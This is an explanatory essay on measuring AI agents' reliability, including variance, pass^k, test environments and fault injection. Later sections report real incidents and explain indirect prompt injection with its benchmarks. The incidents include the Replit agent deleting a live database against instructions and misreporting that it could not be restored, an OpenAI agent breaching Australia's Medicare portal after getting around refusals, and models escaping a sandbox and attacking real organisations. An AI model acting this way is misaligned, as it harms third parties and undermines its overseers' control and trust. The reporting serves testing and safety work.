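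*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's previous set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the new version includes longer tasks. A 27-hour task probably takes an agent hundreds of steps. Under the *p*ⁿ formula, an agent that succeeds half the time over 300 steps must get about 99.8% of them right, so either it rarely makes mistakes or it repairs most of them.

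A 27-hour horizon also means METR expects the agent to fail half of tasks that long. Few businesses would accept that rate, and horizons at higher success rates are much shorter. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon on the older tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If longer tasks differed only in having more independent steps, the 80% horizon would have been about a third of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes. METR had limited data for this model, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

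Its results for GPT-5 suggest why the formula fits badly. On tasks near the model's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 solved about a third on all six attempts, failed about a third on all six, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, it would have solved only about one task in 64 all six times. Its failures therefore depended heavily on the task, not just on chance errors accumulating over the steps.

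A shop might want its agent to handle 99% of refunds correctly, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. So the shop can't tell from the 27-hour figure how often an agent will get a five-minute refund wrong.

METR's horizon tasks are also better defined than most work, with clear instructions and answers that code can check. The November update included some tasks that depend more on judgement, and models did worse on them. For example, one task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

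Results from real workplaces are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%. It also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

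The commentator Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, 33 to 41 times shorter than benchmark scores would predict. Part of that gap arises because METR times professionals who are new to a project. An expert who knows the project might need a tenth of the time, which would still leave a gap of three or four times. The OpenAI figure also includes Naam's own adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Still, the shop has good reason to test an agent on its own refunds rather than rely on a published time horizon.

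### What changes when nobody approves each step

When Auto-GPT's approval pause is on, a test measures both the agent and the person who approves its actions, so the result no longer applies once the user turns the pause off.

Suppose the refund agent proposes a wrong action in 1% of steps, and a clerk who reviews each action stops nine out of ten of the wrong ones. Then 0.1% of the steps that take effect are wrong. Under the *p*ⁿ formula, 95% of 50-step runs succeed with the clerk and 61% succeed without, even though the model, prompt and tools are the same.

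The clerk also keeps small mistakes from growing. Correcting a miscounted date returns the agent to a familiar situation, much as the expert does in DAgger. The logs from the approval period therefore contain few runs in which a mistake went uncorrected for long, so a test set built from them will have almost no examples of the situations that matter most once the clerk is gone.

There are several levels of autonomy between approving every decision and approving none. Huo and colleagues advise organisations to define which decisions a person must review before they take effect, which a person must review afterwards, and which need no review. Each arrangement requires different evidence from testing.

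| Arrangement | What the tests have to show |
|---|---|
| A person approves every action | The person has enough information to recognise bad proposals, and does |
| A person approves only some actions, such as payments | Those actions always reach the person, and the agent handles the rest safely |
| A person reviews actions afterwards | Reviewers find mistakes while the shop can still undo them |
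| Nobody reviews actions | Whole runs succeed often enough, including those in which the agent makes a mistake |

Reviewing finished work can take a lot of effort. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks complete may contain mistakes that need substantial correction by people. Approving actions beforehand isn't reliable either. A clerk who sees only `issue_refund("5127", 30.60)` can't tell that the order belongs to someone other than the customer, and a clerk who has approved 200 correct payments in a row may have stopped reading them.

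A shop that wants to stop requiring a clerk's approval can start by counting how often the clerk rejects the agent's proposed actions. If the clerk rejected 20 of 2,000, the agent was wrong at least about 1% of the time, since the clerk will have missed some mistakes. To estimate how many, the shop can mix 50 deliberately wrong proposals into a test queue. If the clerk stops only 30 of them, the 20 rejections probably represent about 33 real mistakes. The shop can then rerun the 20 known cases in a copy of its systems, let the wrong action take effect, and see whether the agent notices.

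## Why results vary between runs and how many runs a test needs

If the shop reruns one of those rejected cases tomorrow, the agent may handle it correctly even if nobody has changed the model, the prompt or the tools. It may also fail a case that it passed today. Before blaming a change for a new failure, a tester has to know how often the agent's results vary when nothing has changed.

### Where the variation comes from

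Sampling is the most obvious source of variation between runs. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the server picks each token. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at temperature zero the server always picks the most likely one. Runs can still differ at temperature zero. Many reasoning models don't let users set the temperature.

The remaining variation in the model's output starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and stores 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it then adds 8 to 1,000, gets 1,008 and stores 1,010.

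A computer that always adds in the same order makes the same rounding errors every time, so rounding alone wouldn't make runs differ. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the differences mainly to the way servers group requests. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. With a large batch, each processor core can add up all the numbers for one request. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and combine the parts, which changes the order of addition. The refund agent's model might therefore compute slightly different probabilities at noon and at midnight.

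Such differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines sent a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The researchers then rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this batch-invariant computation, all 1,000 answers were identical. However, in a speed test on a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to do work that the standard software did in 26. The fix also requires control of the server, which customers of a hosted model usually lack. Even with the fix, a different chip or software version can still change the output.

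Even with batch-invariant computation, tools can still return different results between runs. A payment service may time out in one run and respond in the next. The correct outcome can also depend on the date. The kettle arrived on 19 October, so an agent that correctly refunds it on 1 December should refuse the same request on 19 December, 61 days after it arrived. To repeat a run, a tester has to restore the date and the order database as well as the prompt.

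Repeatable output does not guarantee reliable behaviour either. If the agent always gives the same answer to one message, the tester learns nothing by running that message again, but a customer who words the complaint differently may still get a different decision.

### How one word can redirect a run

Suppose the model is choosing the next word of a policy search, and "faulty" and "refund" are almost equally likely. A search for "faulty goods" returns the 60-day rule, and the agent refunds the kettle. A search for "refund period" might return only the ordinary 30-day rule, in which case the agent refuses the refund on day 43 and every later message builds on that refusal.

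*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. The researchers collected 60,000 trajectories from three models in two harnesses. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) exceeded 1.5 points. Trajectories often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

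Scores on a single task can vary much more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in business software, describes a task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. The paper attributes this variation to "bifurcation points", which are decisions such as which application to open first or whether to retry a failed operation. Tasks that involved several applications had more of these points, and their scores varied most.

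Results can be stable when a task is tightly constrained. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), agents extracted facts from component datasheets, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 passed all 25 checks in every repeat. A Qwen model got the same verdict across repeats on only 13 of the 25. Most of this inconsistency came from a known problem between the model's reasoning mode and the software serving it. With reasoning switched off, the model passed 25, 24 and 24 checks in three repeats. A tester who sees unstable results should check the serving software before attributing them to the model.

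### pass@k and pass^k

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails a little on every task or always on the same ones. Two other measures help. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. For a task that the agent solves with probability *p* in each independent run,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k = *p*ᵏ.

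For a set of tasks, testers calculate the value for each task and take the average. The table compares two agents on ten tasks.

| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves each task 90% of the time | 90% | Almost 100% | 43% |
| Always solves nine tasks and never the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The shop could use the second agent safely if it identified the tenth kind of complaint and sent those complaints to a clerk. With the first agent, any complaint might go wrong. The two agents are at opposite extremes. With an average of 90%, pass^8 must be between 43% and 90%, and it is higher when the failures are more concentrated.

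The right measure depends on whether a failed attempt can be discarded. A programmer can ask a coding agent for eight solutions and keep one that passes the tests, so pass@8 is relevant. It doesn't suit a refund agent, because a later correct attempt doesn't undo a payment to the wrong customer.

The standard way to estimate pass^k is to calculate the fraction of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs and 56 ways to choose five of the eight successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. Calculating 0.8⁵ instead gives 33%, but this method tends to overstate pass^5.

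### Results for models from 2026

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, including retail refunds, insurance claims and hotel bookings. The researchers ran each task 20 times and reset the databases before every attempt. Code checked the final records for missing, wrong or extra changes.

Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and solved 47.5% of tasks all 20 times, a measure called pass^20. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%, so it must have handled many tasks dependably and struggled on others. The open-weight model Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of runs, only nine points fewer, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of tasks at least once and 10.9% every time. A company that tried each task a few times and kept the best result would greatly overestimate that model's reliability.

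The simulated customers in these tasks were cooperative and never changed their goals. Real customers may well add more variation.

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran coding agents five times on each of its engineering tasks.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with full credit | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Tasks with full credit at least once | 47 | 36 |
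| Tasks with full credit in all five runs | 9 | 15 |

Claude Opus 5.5 is the better choice for somebody who can check several attempts, and GPT-6 Astra for somebody who needs the first attempt to work. A stable overall score can hide inconsistent results on individual tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 varied most within individual tasks, but its good and bad results cancelled out, so its benchmark score was the steadiest from run to run.

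*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports the same cancellation in reruns of 50 benchmark tasks. Between 18% and 46% of the tasks changed score, depending on the model, but the average hardly moved. Tasks originally recorded as successes tended to do worse when rerun, while those recorded as failures tended to do better. After changing a prompt, teams often rerun only the tests that had failed, and some of those will now pass even if the change did nothing.

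### Reliability and accuracy since 2024

Rabanser and colleagues asked whether agents become more reliable as they become more accurate. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted the 26 airline tasks that remained after the audit of τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Each model attempted each task five times under normal conditions, with further runs under altered conditions.

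The researchers used twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | What the metrics cover | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | Compared repeated runs |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Divided accuracy under the change by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Had the agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
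| Safety | Rule violations, severity of harm | Had a language model judge the trajectories |

An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it gives 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it gives higher confidence on tasks where it succeeds than on tasks where it fails. The Brier score combines both measures, using the squared difference between confidence and result.

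To measure outcome consistency, the researchers take the share of successful runs on each task, *p̂*, calculate (2*p̂* − 1)², and average the results over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. The metric is designed to measure consistency separately from success, so an agent that never succeeds gets a perfect score.

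Five runs per task also make an inconsistent agent look more consistent than it is. If each result were a coin toss, the average consistency score would be 0.2 instead of 0, because some tasks would look consistent by luck. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an earlier version of the paper scored consistency too low because a mistake in its formula gave zero to every task whose runs did not all have the same result.

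Reliability rose much less than accuracy, improving moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 60.3% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.795. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 79.5% and 0.829 for the newer model, a gain of 19 points in accuracy and 0.034 in consistency.

Across the 15 agents, outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Agents chose a similar mix of actions from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways. Calibration improved in recent models, but on GAIA they became no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. Violations of τ-bench's rules became rarer, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind.

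Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from how the researchers built the reliability score. It averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and some robustness metrics were already near their maximum, so they couldn't have risen much even if the models improved. The low outcome consistency is stronger evidence of a gap because that metric had room to improve.

In Princeton's tracker, 12 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for handling tool faults, but only two did for handling reworded instructions. Rewording did more damage on GAIA than on τ-bench, where GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy from it. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the instructions can lead an agent to run a different web search.

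The fault test was fairly gentle, however. The published version of the researchers' code picked 20% of calls for a fault, then retried each of those calls up to three times before returning an error. By the code's probabilities, about 2% of calls would end in an error the agent had to handle. Li and colleagues found that roughly 80% of failures in their business tasks, averaged over models, involved trouble with tools, including failed lookups and errors the agent did not recover from. An agent can score well on a test of brief outages and still handle a rejected payment badly.

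Rabanser and colleagues list several limitations of their study. They used two benchmarks with one harness for each, a language model as the safety judge, and metrics that other researchers might not choose. They also set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

They also answer the objection that capable enough models will be reliable, so nobody needs to measure reliability separately. They accept this for an agent with 100% accuracy but reply that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks. The possible range of pass^k shows how close to 100% an agent must get before its average success rate is enough. At 99% average success, pass^8 must be between 92% and 99%, so measuring it separately adds little. At 66.5%, Claude Opus 5's average on the business tasks, pass^8 could be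 anywhere from 4% to 66.5%. The objection may therefore become correct for easy, well-defined work but remain wrong for harder tasks.

Consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gives the same ten ideas every time isn't very useful.

### Variable and systematic failures

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, asked what share of a model's errors changes from run to run. They split error into two parts:

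error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of an agent's error that remains after averaging over many runs, and variance is the part that changes between runs. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. For a task that an agent either passes or fails, with success probability *p*, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)², and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). An agent that solves each of ten tasks 90% of the time has an error of 0.10 per task, of which 0.09 is variance, so its incoherence is 90%. An agent that always solves nine of the tasks and always fails the tenth has an incoherence of zero.

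The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on software bugs and on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that varied between runs.

That might only mean that hard questions take longer and produce more erratic answers. So the researchers also compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs were still more incoherent, although both groups were about equally accurate.

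Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, the errors that remained were more systematic. On the hardest questions, the share of errors that varied between runs stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy.

Averaging *E* answers reduces variance to about 1/*E* of its original size but leaves bias unchanged. The shop could use this method to combine five opinions on whether a claim is valid before it pays, but not to average the results of repeated payments.

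Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence is limited because the models date from 2025, the experiments don't establish why incoherence grows with length, and most of the tasks had clear right answers. The researchers expect systematic error to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing, as it would if the shop rewarded its agent when customers didn't write back.

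In a later experiment, *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared clean tasks with versions that had hazards in the agent's surroundings, and also found mostly systematic losses. The five models that did best on the clean tasks fell from 92.9% on those tasks to 46.3% on the hazardous versions. For all 13 models that made four attempts, more of the loss came from tasks they never solved than from tasks they solved only some of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the clean tasks in one attempt but only 44% of the hazardous ones in its best of four attempts.

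Testers need different methods for variable and systematic failures. Repeated runs expose variable failures. A systematic failure appears in the first run with the task and conditions that trigger it, but repeating a test without them will not expose it.

### How many runs are enough

A team that changes its agent usually wants to know whether the new version is better. Suppose the score from one full pass through a benchmark has a standard deviation σ of 1.5 points, about the level that *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found at temperature zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

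*n* = 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

full passes. A two-point improvement needs nine passes per version and a one-point improvement needs 36. With 500 tasks in the benchmark, 36 passes for each of two versions means 36,000 trajectories.

Variation between runs can easily hide small differences between agents. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran six pairings of coding agent and model 52 times each under fixed conditions. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages, so ranking them from one run each could easily have given the wrong order.

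Testing for rarer failures takes more runs. If an agent fails with probability *r*, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *r*, the team needs enough runs without a failure to bring that chance to 5% or less, which takes about 3/*r* runs. If one run fails, the team needs more runs to support the same claim.

| Claimed failure rate | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
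|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Even an agent that meets the target will often fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 28,000. The team should decide in advance how many runs it will do and how many failures it will accept, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it keeps adding runs until the result looks good.

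The shop also has to judge all those runs. At five minutes each, 3,000 refunds take 250 hours of agent time, which the shop can spread over many computers. But if a model judges the conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, a person would have to review about 150 good conversations.

The 3,000 runs must be independent and resemble the shop's real complaints. Running 30 complaints 100 times each doesn't meet that condition. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports one set of repeated tasks in which 78% of the variation in scores was between tasks and 22% was between runs of the same task. If refunds varied in the same proportions, those 3,000 runs would give about as much information on the overall failure rate as 38 runs of different complaints. To measure the overall rate, the shop should therefore use its runs on new complaints, though repeats are still the right way to measure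 pass^k on a case that matters, such as a stranger asking for somebody else's refund.

Even a test with no failures supports only a narrow claim. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence for the exact configuration in use. If the shop counts only wrong payments as failures, its 3,000 runs don't measure how often the agent makes false promises to customers. When the shop changes the model, prompt or a tool, Pan and colleagues would have it retest whatever the change affects. Adding one sentence to the refund agent's prompt could mean repeating all 3,000 runs.

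## How tools connect a test to the real world

If the shop connected those 3,000 runs to its real payment service, and each run refunded £30.60 for a kettle, the test would cost about £92,000. Testing the fraud model carries no such risk, because a team can score 3,000 old claims in an afternoon without changing anything outside its own computers.

People can also ignore a wrong prediction. If the fraud model flags an honest claim, an investigator can review it and pay anyway, but if the agent refunds the wrong customer, the money has gone before anyone reads the trajectory. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family that made a payment during a test in June 2026, using a cryptocurrency wallet its testers hadn't given it, which OpenAI found out about in September.

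An agent can reach a correct answer and still take an unwanted action. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports on an unreleased OpenAI model that had to list lakes above a certain size. The model worked out the right answer with a program, then uploaded a file to the public internet so that it could cite the file. A test that checked only the answer would have passed this run.

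To catch such side effects, a tester has to compare everything the agent could have changed with its state before the run. That is feasible for one database but not for the internet, which is a good reason to test agents in closed environments.

### Which actions the shop can undo

A tool's worst possible effect determines where a team can safely test it.

| Kind of tool | Example at the refund desk | Where tests can use the real tool |
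|---|---|---|
| Read-only | `get_order` | Almost anywhere, with limits on private data and on the number of requests |
| Reversible | A tool that reserves a replacement kettle | On test accounts, once somebody has tried the undo |
| Irreversible | `issue_refund`, or a tool that emails customers | Only in a limited live trial, with a stand-in before that |

A tool's description doesn't reliably show its category. A tool described as "looks up orders" can delete them if it connects to the database through an account with write permission. The tester should check what the account allows and assume that the agent may eventually do anything on that list.

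Undoing an action can also be incomplete. Restoring last night's backup brings back a deleted order but loses any orders placed this morning. Cancelling a reservation for the last kettle doesn't bring back a customer who saw "out of stock" and went elsewhere.

Developers can sometimes make an irreversible tool reversible. If `issue_refund` holds each payment in a queue for an hour before sending it, a clerk can cancel a mistaken one in that time. The customer waits slightly longer, but the shop can test the agent in more places.

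### Five kinds of test environment

The simplest stand-in is a canned response, a fixed text that the harness returns whenever the agent calls a tool. Canned responses are easy to set up and repeatable, and they let a tester create rare situations on demand, such as a payment service that rejects £34.00. But the text is the same whatever the agent requests. If the model types 5172 instead of 5127, `get_order` still returns the kettle, and the tester doesn't see a mistake that would have brought up somebody else's order in the real system.

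The team can also save the requests and replies from a real run, and the harness plays back a saved reply when the agent makes the same request. These recordings are more realistic than canned text because they preserve the odd formats and missing fields that a person writing replies by hand would probably leave out. They work well for testing the harness, but they fail when the agent makes a request that wasn't recorded. Suppose the team recorded a policy search for "faulty goods" and the agent now searches for "refund period". The harness can return an error, which may fail a good run, or the closest recording, which may mislead the agent. It could also send the search to the live service, but then the test is no longer isolated. If each of the four tool calls in the kettle refund had a 90% chance of matching a recording, only about 66% of runs would match on all four.

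A simulated service keeps its own data and updates it as the agent acts, so it can respond to requests that nobody recorded. The agent can take any path, and a double refund appears as two entries in the simulated accounts. τ-bench and AgenTest both work this way, with a language model playing the customer. Tests in this kind of environment miss problems involving anything its developers left out. If they forgot vouchers, the simulated payment service accepts £34.00 and the agent passes. The simulated customer can also deviate from its instructions, so a failed run isn't always the agent's fault.

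An isolated copy runs the shop's actual software on copied data, with no connection to outside systems. It can reveal wrong permissions, slow queries and mismatched formats that a simulation would miss. It usually still needs a stand-in for the bank, and its data becomes more out of date every day. Copied orders also contain real names and addresses, which the shop has to protect or replace.

The most realistic option is a limited live trial. The shop can begin by letting the agent read real complaints and propose actions while a clerk does the actual work. This shows what the agent would do next, but not how it would handle the results of its own mistakes. The shop can then let the agent pay a few refunds itself. With ten refunds a day and a cap of £40 each, the shop can lose at most £400 a day on refunds. After 30 days without a failure, it has 300 runs, enough to support a claim that the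 agent fails less than once in 100 refunds. The trial provides little evidence about rarer failures, and it may also miss customers who accept a wrongful refusal without complaining.

Mixing real and simulated tools can cause errors that are the test environment's fault, not the agent's. Suppose a test uses the real `get_order` with a simulated `issue_refund`. After the agent issues the simulated refund, the real order record still shows no refund. An agent that checks its work will see this and may reasonably issue the refund again. Tools that share data should therefore all be real or all be simulated.

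### A refund that times out

Fault injection is an old technique in which a tester deliberately makes part of a system fail and observes how the rest responds. In *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025) propose a fault-injection framework for agents, in which testers would introduce tool failures, conflicting goals, and noisy or hostile inputs. Their chapter is a research agenda and reports no measurements.

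Suppose the agent calls `issue_refund("5127", 30.60)`. The payment service sends the money, but the network drops its reply, so the harness adds `error: timed out` to the history. The model repeats the call. As in the kettle refund, the payment service compares the amount requested with the amount the customer paid. If it doesn't also subtract earlier refunds, it accepts the second request, and the customer receives £61.20 for a £30.60 kettle.

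Ordinary testing would probably miss this. If one payment call in 1,000 times out, a test of 500 refunds has a 61% chance of containing no timeouts. A shop with 50,000 refunds a year would see about 50 timeouts. If the money had already moved in half of those cases and the agent always retried, the shop would refund about 25 customers twice. With fault injection, the tester can cause the timeout in every run.

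The tester should make the payment tool fail at two points, once before the money moves and once after. The agent has to try again in the first case, or the customer gets nothing, but it must not pay again in the second. It receives the same error message both times, so it can't tell the cases apart from that message alone, even with a better prompt or model. The agent needs a way to look up whether the payment went through, or a payment tool that it can safely call twice.

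Engineers call such a tool idempotent, which means that repeating a call has no further effect. The usual method is to attach a key to each intended refund:

```
key = complaint number + order number
if a payment is stored under key:
    return the stored result
else:
    pay, store the result under key, and return it
```

The key has to identify the refund rather than the tool call, because the model's second attempt is a new call and would otherwise get a new key. The harness should supply the key, since the model might write a different one each time. The service should store completed payments but not rejected requests, or the kettle agent's corrected request for £30.60 would get back the old rejection of £34.00. The service must also check the key and pay as a single operation, so that two simultaneous requests with the same key can't both trigger a payment.

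To test the safeguard, the tester runs both timeouts and counts the payments in the service's own records, which should show exactly one per run. The agent's closing message is weaker evidence, because the agent could write "I've refunded £30.60" after either one payment or two.

Testers can also inject faults such as an empty search result, an outdated price or a reply cut off halfway. These may be harder to handle than a timeout because the agent receives no error message. Even a model that handles brief outages well may treat an empty result as correct.

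### Instructions hidden in tool results

A tool can also work correctly and return text that changes what the agent does next. Tool results appear in the same history as the developers' instructions, so the model may depart from its task and follow an instruction in a customer's complaint or on a web page. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

Older programs have a related weakness, in which text typed into a form can run as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate the two, although developers train them to give some sources more weight than others. Any text an outsider can write, including reviews, emails and file names, is therefore untrusted input.

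The text can come from the model itself as well as from an attacker. Financial Express also reports that an unreleased OpenAI research model inserted unrelated instructions into its own task summaries, and that OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.

Benchmarks test for prompt injection by planting instructions in tool results and checking whether the agent follows them. InjecAgent (Zhan et al., 2024) uses 1,054 cases with prepared tool responses. AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) simulates services such as email and banking, with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases. Its code checks both whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it followed the planted instructions. Both checks are needed because an agent that refused to read any email would resist every attack planted there but fail tasks that depend on email.

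A single average can understate the risk from attackers. The calculations for held-out tests depend on future inputs resembling the test inputs, but an attacker chooses inputs because they work. An attacker can also keep trying and needs only one success, so pass@k, here the chance that at least one of k attacks succeeds, describes the risk better than the average does. In the results Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, attacks succeeded about one time in 20 with a single attempt and about one time in three with ten attempts.

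A fixed set of attacks also goes out of date. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. A team should therefore test with attacks that adapt to its own agent. It should also limit the damage a successful attack can do, for example with permission checks in code that apply regardless of what the model has read.

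### Replit's live database

Replit runs a service whose agent writes and hosts software for its users. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an application. According to his posts at the time, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin had told it not to make any changes without permission.

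The assumption that development work could not touch live data proved false. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, and wrote that this should never have been possible. Replit then began separating development and production databases automatically. Lemkin's instruction had made a deletion less likely, but the agent still had permission to delete data.

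The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but a rollback did restore it. A team that had practised restoring the database would have known this without relying on the agent's answer. The agent said it deleted the data because it panicked after a query came back empty. Models' accounts of their own behaviour are unreliable, but testers can easily inject an empty query result and see how the agent responds in an isolated copy of the database, where a deletion would not affect the real data.

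### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an internal agent a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*, the agent was supposed to find published statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the safeguards public models usually have. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then early on 19 June broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

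The Medicare portal held combined figures on health care use, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*), but the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident unacceptable. Albanese said the agent had met several refusals and found a way around them (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*).

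This test assumed that looking something up on the web is a read-only action. The question only required reading, but the agent's tools could send requests that made the server do other things, and the agent created a small file there. The test also relied on other organisations' access controls to stop the agent, although those organisations had not agreed to take part. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI confirms that the activity happened during internal training and evaluation, and apologises for it.

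Nobody noticed the incident at the time. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs, but didn't notify the Australian agency responsible until 10 September. Checking the agent's answers would not have reliably caught this kind of behaviour. In another incident Forlini describes, a model bypassed a government website's controls to download 24 years of hospital bed data, and the automated grader marked some of its responses correct.

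OpenAI says it has since blocked models from using the live internet during training and evaluation, and now monitors all such runs for misbehaviour. Blocking access protects other people's websites but makes research agents harder to test. A saved copy of the web, like any recording, may not include what the agent asks for.

### Claude models on the real internet

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In September Anthropic added a fourth, from January, which the first review had missed.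 A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the test machines were connected. Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests had misunderstood each other about this, and neither had checked whether the machines were isolated.

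In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked, in four runs, a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

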